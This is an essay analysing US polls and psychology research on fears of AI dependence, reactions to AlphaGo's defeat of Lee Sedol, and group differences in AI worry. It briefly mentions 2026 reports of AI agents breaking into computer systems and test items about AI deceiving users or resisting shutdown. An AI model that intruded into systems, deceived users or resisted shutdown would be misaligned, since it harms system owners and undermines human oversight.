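Most Americans see a serious risk that people will come to depend on AI. In the October 2026 poll for ABC, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, almost as many as saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. The 62% included majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (63%) and Republicans (55%), according to ABC News. The 13-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is less than half the 30-point gap on whether AI will increase economic inequality. Adults under 50 were more worried, at 67%, which implies a figure of about 57% for older adults if the two groups are roughly equal in size.

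People who agree that this risk is high may mean very different things. Some may mean losing a skill through disuse, like a driver who can't find her way without satellite navigation because she stopped practising. Others may mean handing over decisions, like a bank manager who could judge a loan application well but approves whatever the software recommends. Still others may mean coming to need a machine for company or judgement, like a teenager who consults a chatbot after every quarrel with a friend. The Czech account of the poll in iDNES.cz describes people gradually losing the ability to decide because they use AI, which sounds most like disuse, but ABC's wording doesn't specify the cause.

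An AI system could remain under human control, obeying every instruction, and still leave people unable to manage without it.

### Losing skills

In June 2025, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues surveyed 5,023 adults from the Pew Research Center's probability-based panel for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). They asked whether the increased use of AI would make people better or worse at each of four abilities.

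| Ability | Worse | Better | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking creatively | 53% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Forming meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% | 25% | 20% |
| Making difficult decisions | 40% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| Solving problems | 38% | 29% | 15% | 17% |

Pessimists outnumbered optimists on all four abilities, by ten to one on relationships but only by about four to three on problem solving. Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) reports similar results from a later survey on the same abilities, with majorities negative about creativity and relationships and opinion more balanced on the other two. The research firm SSRS did the fieldwork for both surveys, so they aren't completely independent.

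Only 40% in the Pew survey expected people to get worse at making difficult decisions, 22 points fewer than saw a high risk in the ABC poll. People may have become more pessimistic in the sixteen months between the surveys, but the questions also differ. Pew asked for a prediction and accepted "better" and "not sure" as answers. The ABC poll asked about a risk, and people can think a risk is high without expecting the harm to happen. Pew's question also didn't specify whether people would have AI to help them. Someone who expects to solve more problems with a chatbot, even as her own skills fade, could reasonably answer "better." The ABC poll ruled out that interpretation by specifying "without AI."

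Another Pew question was more closely related to disuse. About half of respondents (51%) were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, and 31% were somewhat concerned. Far fewer (21%) were extremely or very concerned that people would miss chances to improve their lives by being too reluctant to use AI.

Kennedy and colleagues also asked the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason in their own words, and sorted the answers into categories. The most common reason, given by 27% of this group, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. It was followed by inaccurate information (18%), doubts about whether people can control AI (17%), and AI's use for crime and other bad purposes (11%). About 15% of all adults raised lost abilities or connections, and about 10% raised control. Lost abilities and connections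 were also the most common concern among people who rated AI's benefits as low.

Loss of control would probably rank higher now, since these answers predate the 2026 reports of AI agents breaking into computer systems. But the ranking suggests that, without a list to choose from, more people think of what AI does to its users than of machines escaping control. The 27% covers laziness, weaker critical thinking and lost relationships, so it doesn't show which of these worries people most.

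The answers show more clearly what people think they would lose. A woman in her thirties wrote that many people are "inclined to seek the path of least resistance", and that overcoming hardship is essential to forming character. A schoolteacher in her forties feared that children would leave the difficult parts of learning to AI and never feel "the struggle of what real learning is". Neither woman's argument depends on AI giving bad answers. If people develop through effort, a machine that is always right could do more harm than one that makes mistakes, because people would have no reason to check its work.

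Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* also reports that voters repeatedly raised the decline of human skills and critical thinking, along with misinformation, in their written answers. Polls about schools may reflect the same concern about skills. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 64% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier. Opinion was closer in the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, where 36% thought AI would help education and 40% disagreed. Both questions also cover cheating, costs and many other issues, so they are only weak evidence of concern about lost skills.

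### Handing over decisions

People accept AI as an assistant much more readily than as a decision-maker. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or which patient is treated first. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involved. Support for letting AI assist was 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. The respondents were volunteers, so the sample may be somewhat unusual, but that would not explain such a large gap between assisting and deciding.

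In the Pew survey, 60% thought AI should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country, and 47% wanted no role for it in selecting juries. Far fewer ruled it out for developing new medicines (18%) or identifying crime suspects (22%).

People seem most reluctant to rely on machines for decisions that call for judgement about other people or about what a society should do. This is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's survey, in which two thirds of Americans agreed that the replacement of human decision-making was a good reason not to build superhuman AI.

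These answers show what people would allow rather than what they expect to happen. Someone may oppose letting software decide on parole and still fear that courts will allow it.

In its March 2026 poll, Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Still, 81% preferred to rely on both, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone. Brian O'Neill, the Quinnipiac computer scientist, took this as a sign of the lack of trust in AI seen throughout the poll.

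Trust was low. In the same poll, 76% said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and 21% said most or almost all of the time. YouGov (2026) found a few days later that 64% had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions. But distrust can't fully explain the scan answers. Since only 3% chose AI alone and about 2% gave no answer, at least 16% of the sample mostly trusted AI and still wanted a human involved. And at least 60% (76 + 84 − 100) mostly distrusted AI's information but still wanted it involved in reading their scans.

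Some people may want a person to be responsible for the result. A doctor who misses a tumour can explain the mistake to the patient and face consequences for it in a way that software can't. The Rutgers answers fit this motive, because people objected most to decisions made without human supervision. But they fit distrust equally well, because a supervisor can also catch errors.

Choosing both could also simply be the sensible way to get the best reading. A tool that is more accurate than a human may still be less accurate than the two together, if the human notices things the tool misses. Quinnipiac's question didn't rule this out or mention any drawback to having both.

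Quinnipiac's single question can't separate these motives, but a follow-up experiment could. Pollsters could tell some respondents that AI alone had proven more accurate than AI and a doctor together, and tell others that a named doctor would be legally responsible for the AI's reading without looking at the scan. If demand for a human reader fell sharply in the first group, the motive was probably accuracy, and if it fell in the second, the motive was probably responsibility.

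### Needing machines for company or judgement

Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that two thirds of respondents in August 2025 worried that people would abandon human relationships for AI companions. Yet when Quinnipiac asked Americans in March 2026 what they had used AI tools for, only 5% said companionship and 15% said personal advice. Most people who fear that AI will replace human company must therefore be worried about other people or about the future. The 5% may be too low, because some people may not want to tell a phone interviewer that they talk to a chatbot for company.

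People are more open to some personal uses of AI than to others. In the Pew survey, 46% thought AI should play at least a small role in providing mental health support. But 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and 66% said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love.

In interviews, people often combine this fear with the fear of losing skills. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* quotes a woman who spoke to the Associated Press for its October 2026 poll. She called AI wonderful for some purposes but expected overuse to weaken personal connections. She also thought it could make people lazy, because "information is just given to them". A 33-year-old mother from Missouri told the Washington Post, according to iDNES.cz, that she had found AI very useful in a legal dispute over housing but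 didn't want her two children to use it as a substitute for human contact.

### Why people keep using AI

Many people who fear dependence on AI are willing to use it. In the Pew survey, 73% of adults would let AI assist them at least a little with daily activities, and 51% were highly concerned about people's ability to do things on their own, so at least 24% (73 + 51 − 100) held both views. Spinrad's survey of computer users had already found the same combination of attitudes in 1965.

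The contradiction may be smaller than it seems. People who would accept only "a little" help made up 60 of the 73 percentage points. Someone who worries about losing her skills could use AI to look up train times and still write her own letters.

Some people use AI because their job requires it. Rutgers reports that 44% of employed adults used AI for work and that 31% said their job required it. If everyone in the second group is also in the first, about 70% of those who used AI for work had to. But 68% of all adults used it for personal purposes, which job requirements don't explain.

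Convenience probably explains more of the personal use. In the Pew survey, a quarter of Americans rated AI's benefits to society as high, and 41% of them gave efficiency and saved time as a reason. But those are enthusiasts' reasons, and they may not explain why worried people keep using AI. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers survey, said that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". This is plausible, but the published findings directly measure only the job requirement.

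In the Pew survey, 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. A person can avoid opening a chatbot but can't easily stop a bank or an employer from using AI, so a lack of control explains people's exposure to AI better than their deliberate use of it.

Another explanation is that people expect others to become dependent but think they can avoid it themselves. In polls about jobs and the general risks of AI, people similarly expect more harm to society than to themselves. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the questions about lost abilities concern "people" in general, not the respondents themselves. Regular users may also overestimate how well they understand AI. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but daily users correctly judged only 49% of a set of statements about it, compared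 with 48% for the whole sample.

The most worrying explanation is that some people are already dependent and would find it hard to stop. These polls provide no evidence for or against it. Someone who can no longer write a difficult letter by herself might honestly say that she uses a chatbot because it saves time. To find out, researchers would have to compare how well people write without a chatbot before and after months of using one.

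## How do people react when a machine outdoes them?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. The match put nobody in danger, and Lee earned $170,000 from it, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book about AI and games. Many people still found the result upsetting. Their reactions help show how obsolescence feels when income and safety aren't at stake.

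### Lee Sedol and the people watching

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. The game has far too many possible positions for anyone to calculate, so strong players rely heavily on intuition. Many people had expected that computers would need at least another decade to master it. A Korean enthusiast recalls in Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods* that every Go player was sure Lee would win. Lee had predicted he would lose at most one game.

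He had expected to win at least four games, but within a few days he had lost the first three, and with them the match. After winning the fourth, he said he had perhaps never "felt so good after winning just one match", as the journalists Lee and Park (2017) report in *I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world*.

For *Us vs. Them* (2017), Oh and colleagues interviewed 22 people about how they experienced the AlphaGo match and how their views of AI changed. They talked about AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a person, and dreaded that it would become a threat to their existence. AlphaGo could only play Go, so they must have feared what might follow it. Oh and colleagues call this relationship with AI confrontational. But a contest between a human and a machine would encourage anyone to talk about rivals, and 22 interviews can't show how common the dread was.

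Some people reacted with sadness. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis celebrated AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol by tweeting "We landed it on the moon" (cited in *Us vs. Them*), but the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2019) wrote in *A sad victory* that the match felt nothing like the moon landing, and that people might be losing more than they gained. She allowed that her sadness might be sympathy for Lee, or nostalgia that people would get over. In South Korea, people spoke of an "AlphaGo shock", though Maeng (2018) notes in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society* that the match also led to unprecedented interest in AI technology.

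The interviewees spoke of AlphaGo as if it were a person, but Lee missed having a human opponent. A DeepMind engineer sat across the board and placed the program's stones, and Lee found it odd not to try to work out what his opponent was thinking and feeling, according to The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024). In Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he says AlphaGo played so well that he felt alienated.

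Lee's defeat seems to have hurt him badly, even though AlphaGo didn't feel like a person to him. This doesn't fit easily with Granulo and colleagues' theory that machines threaten self-worth less than human rivals do. His self-worth may have depended on being the best at Go, in which case it would matter little whether a person or a machine was better.

### Playing on after defeat

Lee retired in 2019. He has said that losing to AI felt as if his entire world were collapsing, according to the technology news site The Decoder. His older brother Lee Sang Hoon, also a professional, found the match shocking too, but he still competes and now trains with AI. Chess players, who have lived with superior machines for longer, can sound relaxed about them. The former world champion Garry Kasparov said that AI hasn't hurt chess and that people remain interested in human players. Magnus Carlsen, a later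 world champion, called the program AlphaZero his hero.

Go professionals learned from AI programs because the programs' strange tactics worked. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), which covers 30,995 matches among 357 Korean professionals, reports that players now study in a completely different way, using AI as their tutor.

A Go player could improve by learning from AI and still lose something. *Human and Smart Machine Co-Learning with Brain Computer Interface* (2018) describes seven games in which the Japanese program DeepZenGo beat three professionals. One of them, Chun-Hsun Chou, said afterwards that AI challenges what professionals know about the layout of a game, which people had learned and taught for hundreds of years. The paper also quotes a former adviser to computer Go programs, who said, "I am advised now instead." Lee has compared learning from AI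 to looking at the answer sheet.

Professionals' games have changed as well. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured "tension", or how strongly fights in different parts of the board depend on each other, in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used a Go program to estimate who would end up owning each point, then added stones at random and recorded which areas changed together. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before.

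The paper's title slightly overstates AI's role, since the rise began about eight years before AlphaGo, when programs were improving but still couldn't beat top professionals. Human players also make more mistakes as the fights accumulate, while programs make few throughout the game. Professionals may have become more willing to enter complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as a program would. Earlier research summarised by Cerioli and colleagues links AI to better and more original moves, but also to players converging on fewer patterns.

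Amateur Go players questioned DeepMind's account of its proprietary program AlphaGo and helped to create an alternative called Leela Zero. Minocher (2024) examines their response in *The technological drama of AI*, using more than 800 posts that players wrote on Reddit between 2016 and 2020. He criticises earlier research on AlphaGo, including the interviews by Oh and colleagues, for overlooking what the players themselves did. Minocher draws on a theory that groups who lose self-esteem and prestige because of a new technology look for ways to make up for the loss. Helping to build a machine that plays better than they do is an unusual way for players to do this, but it gives them a part in the change.

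After a decade, AI has become ordinary in Korean Go broadcasts. Kwak (2026), in *When AI Becomes Routine*, analysed about 1,900 hours of commentary from 2016 to 2025. In recent broadcasts by the big Go channels, a graph of AI's estimate of each player's chance of winning is on screen about 98% of the time. Yet commentators mention AI or refer to its output in only 2.63% of sentences, and they often discuss the chance of winning without naming AI as the source. Kwak takes this as a sign that AI has become part of normal practice, but warns that commentators may just avoid describing a graph viewers can already see. Commentators who found the graph humiliating would also have a reason not to mention it.

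These studies are good evidence that people kept playing Go after AlphaGo and that professionals learned from AI. They are weaker evidence about how players feel, because a player can improve while enjoying the game less. They also miss many of the people who took defeat hardest, since someone who quits Go no longer plays in tournaments and probably stops posting about it.

### Threats to jobs and threats to identity

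Psychologists who study reactions to robots distinguish realistic threats, which concern jobs, resources and safety, from identity threats, which concern what makes humans distinctive. A translator who fears she won't be able to pay her rent because of AI faces a realistic threat. A retired translator with no income to lose still faces an identity threat if she feels diminished because software can now translate poetry.

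Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, tested whether a robot's autonomy makes people feel threatened. They showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks, and presented the robots either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, or as only able to follow commands. People who thought the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity. They also had a more negative attitude to robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

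The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an experiment's effect on one attitude passes through another. Both kinds of threat helped to explain why people who saw autonomous robots were more hostile, and realistic threat often explained more. Identity therefore seems to matter in its own right, but often less than jobs and safety. This conclusion is less certain than the main result because the researchers controlled what people heard about the robots, not how threatened they felt. Someone who came to dislike the robots might have reported every kind of threat as a result.

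An earlier experiment by Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues examined reactions to robots that could outperform people, rather than robots that could disobey them. Participants saw either an android, which closely resembles a person, or a humanoid robot, which has a roughly human shape but is obviously a machine. Among participants who heard that the robots could outperform humans at physical and mental tasks, those who saw the android felt more threatened than those who saw the humanoid robot. Among participants who heard nothing about the robots' abilities, appearance made no significant difference. Being outdone may therefore be more threatening when the machine looks like us.

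People also bring up threats to identity without being asked. Ferrari et al. describe a Japanese study in which 900 people watched videos of humanlike robots in everyday situations and commented freely. Many comments expressed fears that people would use the robots for evil, or that robots would threaten human relationships and identity.

### The AI effect

Turkle argued in 1984 that computers led people to define humans by emotion instead of reason. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists then at Stanford University, tested a similar idea after noticing that people who discussed AlphaGo's victories often turned to what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes their experiments, which began with 20 human traits. Santoro and Monin thought AI shared ten of them.

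| Shared with AI | Distinctive to humans |
|---|---|
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humour |
| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
| Recognising faces | Feeling happy |
| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
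| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

To check the list of traits, Santoro and Monin asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each one. The gap was small for the shared traits and large for the distinctive ones. In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the "AI revolution" or trees, then rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential. Santoro and Monin call this the AI effect, and they found it again when they only told people that AI was improving.

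The researchers had also expected people to rate the shared traits as less essential, but those who read about AI considered logic and language as essential as other people did. The participants therefore placed more weight on love and morality without placing less on reason, whereas many of the people Turkle met had replaced one definition of humanity with another.

These participants may not have felt outdone. The 200 people who checked the list rated humans as more capable than AI on all 20 traits, even doing computations and remembering things, which computers have done better for decades. The main experiment may therefore show how people react to a machine that is catching up with them, and they might react differently to one that has overtaken them.

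The experiments are also dated. In an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin explain that participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They wonder whether people who routinely use these tools still feel threatened by advances in AI. Participants gave their ratings in one short session, so the results can't show whether the effect lasts.

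Some later evidence conflicts with this. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, a developmental psychologist who blogs as pilyoung describes research in which people who encountered ChatGPT began to question whether the human mind was unique, both in what it can do and in its capacity to feel. If feelings seem less special too, people can't so easily rely on them to set humans apart from machines.

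*AI-induced dehumanization* suggests why results might differ. In its experiments, people attributed a humanlike mind to AI agents with social and emotional skills, then judged real employees as less human and treated them worse. But when the agents had abilities that no human could have, people contrasted them with humans instead. Perhaps people emphasise what is special about humans when AI seems alien, but see humans as more like machines when it seems friendly and familiar.

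### Rivals and tools

In experiments by Reich and Teeny, people felt more confident in their own creative abilities after seeing work they believed AI had made. According to Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, people who thought AI had written a joke rated its writer's sense of humour about 16% lower than people who thought a human had written it. They were also about 15% more confident that they could write a better joke. The researchers found the same pattern for visual art, a captioned cartoon, a short story and a highly praised poem.

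This boost to confidence looks like good news for people who do creative work, but it depends on a low opinion of AI. According to a summary by New York University's business school, NYU Stern, people see AI as a "lower bar" to compare themselves with. The effect doesn't work the same way in science and mathematics, where people think AI is at least as capable as humans. If people came to think as highly of AI's jokes, the boost might disappear. A professional illustrator might also react differently from someone who draws occasionally, because she has more to lose and has probably looked at AI images more closely.

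When people lose directly to a machine, their confidence seems to fall. OwnYourAI's *Being Human in the Age of Superhuman AI*, a summary by an AI vendor, describes an experiment in which people played a visual reasoning game against what they believed was an AI system. Those it outperformed felt less in control of their actions and less able to do the task, and these feelings contributed to greater anxiety about AI. Losing to another person would probably lower their confidence too, so the result may have little to do with machines.

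People who use AI as a tool can have the opposite experience. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports on ethnographic research with people who had made chatbots part of their everyday lives. They most often described feeling more able to shape their lives according to their own goals. "My colleagues actually say that I speak differently and I think broader," one of them said. Some credited chatbots with helping them understand their own emotions. People who found chatbots useless or demoralising would be less likely to use them every day, so this group probably had better experiences than most. But the results suggest that a system that makes people feel less capable when they compete against it could make them feel more capable when it assists them.

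### Adaptation and loss

People who adapt by changing what they value can still lose a source of self-worth. The AI effect concerns what makes humans in general special. A mathematician may decide that love is more essential to being human than logic, which may protect her pride in being human. But it does much less to protect her pride in being a good mathematician, especially if she spent twenty years becoming one.

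Monin expects employers to value interpersonal skills more as AI spreads, and Simmons suggests that teachers and carers might gain respect and money while lawyers lose some. That would give some people a new source of worth, but not necessarily those who lost the old one. A lawyer who is good at logic and bad with clients would gain nothing. The experiments measured only what people consider essential to being human, so they offer little evidence that anyone will pay more for those qualities.

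Go professionals kept playing and learning after a machine had clearly surpassed them, which is encouraging. Lee Sang Hoon may have found this easier than his brother did, since he, like most professionals, already knew that someone else was better. But Go players have a protection that most workers lack, because they compete against other people for audiences who want to watch people, and no program can take their place in the tournament. A company that needs an illustration may not care whether a person or a program drew it.

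## Who is more afraid, and who is less?

Which group of Americans is most afraid of AI depends on the question. In 2026, adults under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of human extinction. In 2025, women were more opposed than men to building superhuman AI. Frequent users of AI tend to be more hopeful about it, but they are as pessimistic about jobs and privacy as non-users.

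### The error in small groups

Comparisons between groups are less certain than national figures because each group is only part of the sample. A random sample of 200 people has a margin of error of 6.9 points before weighting, which usually widens it. In May 2026, AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,117 adults and reported a margin of 3.8 points for the whole sample, 5.9 for its 412 Republicans and 8.7 for its 219 independents.

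The gap between two groups is even less certain. If each group has 200 respondents, the margin for the difference between them is √(6.9² + 6.9²), or 9.8 points, and about 13 points with weighting like AP-NORC's. A reported 10-point gap between two such groups may therefore be due to chance.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 47% of the 213 respondents under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of the 289 who were 65 or older. This 17-point gap is convincing because it is larger than the margin of error, which is about 11 points after weighting. The gap between Democrats (41%) and Republicans (36%) on the same question is only 5 points, with a margin of error of about 7.5, so the parties may not have differed at all.

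### Age

Older Americans used to be clearly more uneasy about AI than younger ones. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the share of each age group who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
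| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

In 2024 the oldest group was 20 points more concerned than the youngest. Two years later the gap was 4 points, almost entirely because young adults had become more concerned. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose over those two years, from 61% to 73%, while the share in the oldest group rose from 58% to 63%.

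On other questions, young adults are now the most negative. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. The share of young adults who thought so was 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. The share who did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year. In October 2026, according to ABC News, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 59% of those in their thirties and 53% of those 40 and over.

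The polls probably rank the age groups differently because Pew asked how AI makes people feel, while Gallup and ABC asked people to judge its effects. A retired woman may feel uneasy about a technology she rarely uses without concluding that it does more harm than good.

Young adults' pessimism is mainly about AI's effects on areas such as the environment, education and jobs, rather than about machines escaping control. When the Annenberg centre asked about six areas in summer 2026, the widest age gap was on the environment, where 67% of adults under 30 and 35% of those 65 and over expected a negative impact. Older people were much less sure, but the gap was still about 25 points among people who gave an opinion. The gap was 22 points on education and 19 on jobs.

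Young workers don't seem especially worried about their own jobs either. In the centre's spring survey, about 33% of workers under 30 feared losing their job or working fewer hours because of AI, compared with 48% of those aged 30 to 49. People in their twenties may have less to lose, since many haven't settled on a career. They may also be worried about jobs they hope to get, which the question didn't cover.

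Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios notes that research suggests actual job losses to AI are lower. Such stories could make young people pessimistic, but people who already dislike AI may also be quicker to blame it when a friend loses a job.

Lack of experience can't explain the pessimism either. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026) reports that most adults under 30 use chatbots and that this age group is the most sceptical about AI's future.

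For superhuman AI, the age pattern was reversed in autumn 2025. In Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute, people aged 18 to 34 made up 39% of those willing to let development go ahead under the conditions of the time, a group the firm describes as younger than the population. Those who wanted a permanent halt or proof of safety first were older, with 45% aged 55 or over. Young adults could dislike AI's effects on schools and the environment and still find a far more capable machine exciting. They may have changed their minds since, as they have on other questions. In December 2025, Fox News found that voters under 30 were more inclined than those 65 and over to favour careful development over a race with countries like China.

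### Party

In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. The 16-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is too large to be chance. Even if Ipsos asked only half of its sample this question, and each party made up about a third of that half, the margin of error for the gap would be about 7 points before weighting.

In Politico's September poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters called destruction almost certain. The gap between them came mostly from those who saw a "significant" risk. According to The Blaze, 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters gave that answer, while 29% and 27%, respectively, saw a "moderate" risk. Party therefore seems to matter little among people who are most certain of disaster and more among those who consider it a serious possibility. ABC's published results include no "almost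 certain" answer, so its 40% and 24% probably combine both groups.

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but Democrats are now the more worried party. *Majority of Americans Believe AI is a Risk to Humans* (The Messenger, 2023) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 70% of 2020 Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters were worried about AI. Pew also found more concern among Republicans from 2021 until June 2025, when the parties drew level at 50% and 51%, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found almost no difference, with 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans giving AI one of the two highest ratings for risk to society. A year later, ABC found that 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans considered AI bad for society.

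The Rutgers survey, which has repeated its questions since late 2024, shows the swing more directly. In its first wave, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By summer 2026, the share had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence stayed at 46%, so the national figure alone does not show the change.

The obvious explanation is the change of president. Joe Biden was in office during the first wave, and Donald Trump, who has since called warnings about AI a "hoax", during the latest. Democrats may trust AI less when they distrust the government overseeing it, and Republicans may have taken their view from Trump. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that people tend to follow their own party's politicians on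 divisive issues.

Loyalty to Trump may not fully explain the swing in the Rutgers survey, because his keenest supporters like AI only slightly more than Republicans overall. According to Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026), 57% of Republican voters who identified with Trump's MAGA movement had a favourable view of AI in April 2026, compared with 53% of all Republicans. The second group includes the first, so the gap between MAGA supporters and other Republicans is wider than four points. Some of the swing could also come from people who switched party, or from differences between samples of online volunteers.

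Republicans' greater confidence in AI hasn't made them oppose regulation. In the latest Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict rules, a smaller gap than in their confidence. But when Hatz and colleagues surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023, officials from the two parties had similar expectations of AI and disagreed about policy. In 2022, 75% of Democratic officials and 43% of Republican officials thought the government should regulate AI. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, 84% and 68% did.

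The gap on regulation is wider when pollsters ask about the government's performance. In the ABC poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the federal government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. A Republican who wants strict rules may be reluctant to criticise a Republican president, while a Democrat has an extra reason to do so. Boston 25 News reports a similar gap on speed in the Associated Press and NORC's October poll, in which about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

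Party differences could explain only a small part of the age gap, even if young adults are more often Democrats. If Democrats' share were 15 points higher among people under 30 than among people over 40, and Republicans' share 15 points lower, ABC's 16-point party gap on whether AI is bad for society would make young adults only 2.4 points more negative (0.15 × 16). The actual age gap was 12 points.

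### Sex and education

In the Future of Life Institute's survey of Americans, an estimated 22% of men and 11% of women supported building superhuman AI. These figures are estimates because Bryson Gillette published the make-up of each camp but not the views of each sex. Supporters were 16% of the sample and 66% male, so male supporters were about 10.6% of the sample. If men were 49% of the sample, about 22% of them were supporters (10.6 / 49). By the same method, an estimated 69% of women and 59% of men wanted a permanent halt or proof of safety first.

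Men were about twice as likely as women to support development, but most men did not support it. Similar shares of men (68%) and women (66%) expected someone to build superhuman AI.

Women are less enthusiastic about ordinary AI as well. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared a 2024 sample of the public with 1,013 people who worked on AI or researched it. Among the public, 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women did.

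McClain and colleagues describe the gap between men and women as wider among experts than among the public. That is true in percentage points (27 against 10), but in both groups men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to be positive about AI. The gap evidently persists among people who know the technology well, so ignorance is a poor explanation for it. One possible reason is that women expect AI to serve them less well. Of the experts, 75% said the people who design AI take men's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, while only 44% said the same of women's perspectives. The researchers didn't test whether that belief causes the gap.

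Education is more closely related to hope about AI than to fear of it. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 48.3% of people with no education beyond high school rated AI's risk to society as high, as did 48.1% of people with a four-year degree. But 27.8% of degree holders expected large benefits, compared with 20.8% of the high school group, and 54.5% of degree holders supported federal funding for AI research, compared with 35.2% of the high school group. This fits well with Lee's finding from 1963 that hope and unease about computers are separate attitudes.

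### Tested and claimed knowledge

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who knew more about AI were more opposed to superhuman AI, but people who said they knew more were more in favour of it. Bryson Gillette measured knowledge with 16 questions about what AI can already do. About a quarter of respondents got at least 12 right, and 15% got seven or fewer.

| | High scorers | Middle | Low scorers |
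|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is a good reason not to build superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Want a permanent halt, or proof of safety first | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Support development under current conditions | 13% | 15% | 23% |

People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert had views closer to those of the low scorers. When asked separately about unrestricted development, 46% of them supported it, compared with 39% of low scorers. They also made up 36% of the people who supported superhuman AI under current conditions. Of all those supporters, 42% used AI every day.

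The two measures probably capture different things, so these results need not conflict. People who call themselves experts are partly reporting confidence, which comes with liking a technology and using it a lot. High scorers used AI about as often as everyone else. Rutgers likewise found that daily users were much more likely than others to say they understood AI but scored almost the same on a test.

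The groups differed in other ways. High scorers were older (47% were 55 or over) and more educated, while low scorers were often young and 78% had no college degree. Since older people were more opposed to superhuman AI anyway, some of the 31-point gap on extinction may be due to age. The test also favoured people who believe AI can deceive its users or resist shutdown, and those people have more reason to worry.

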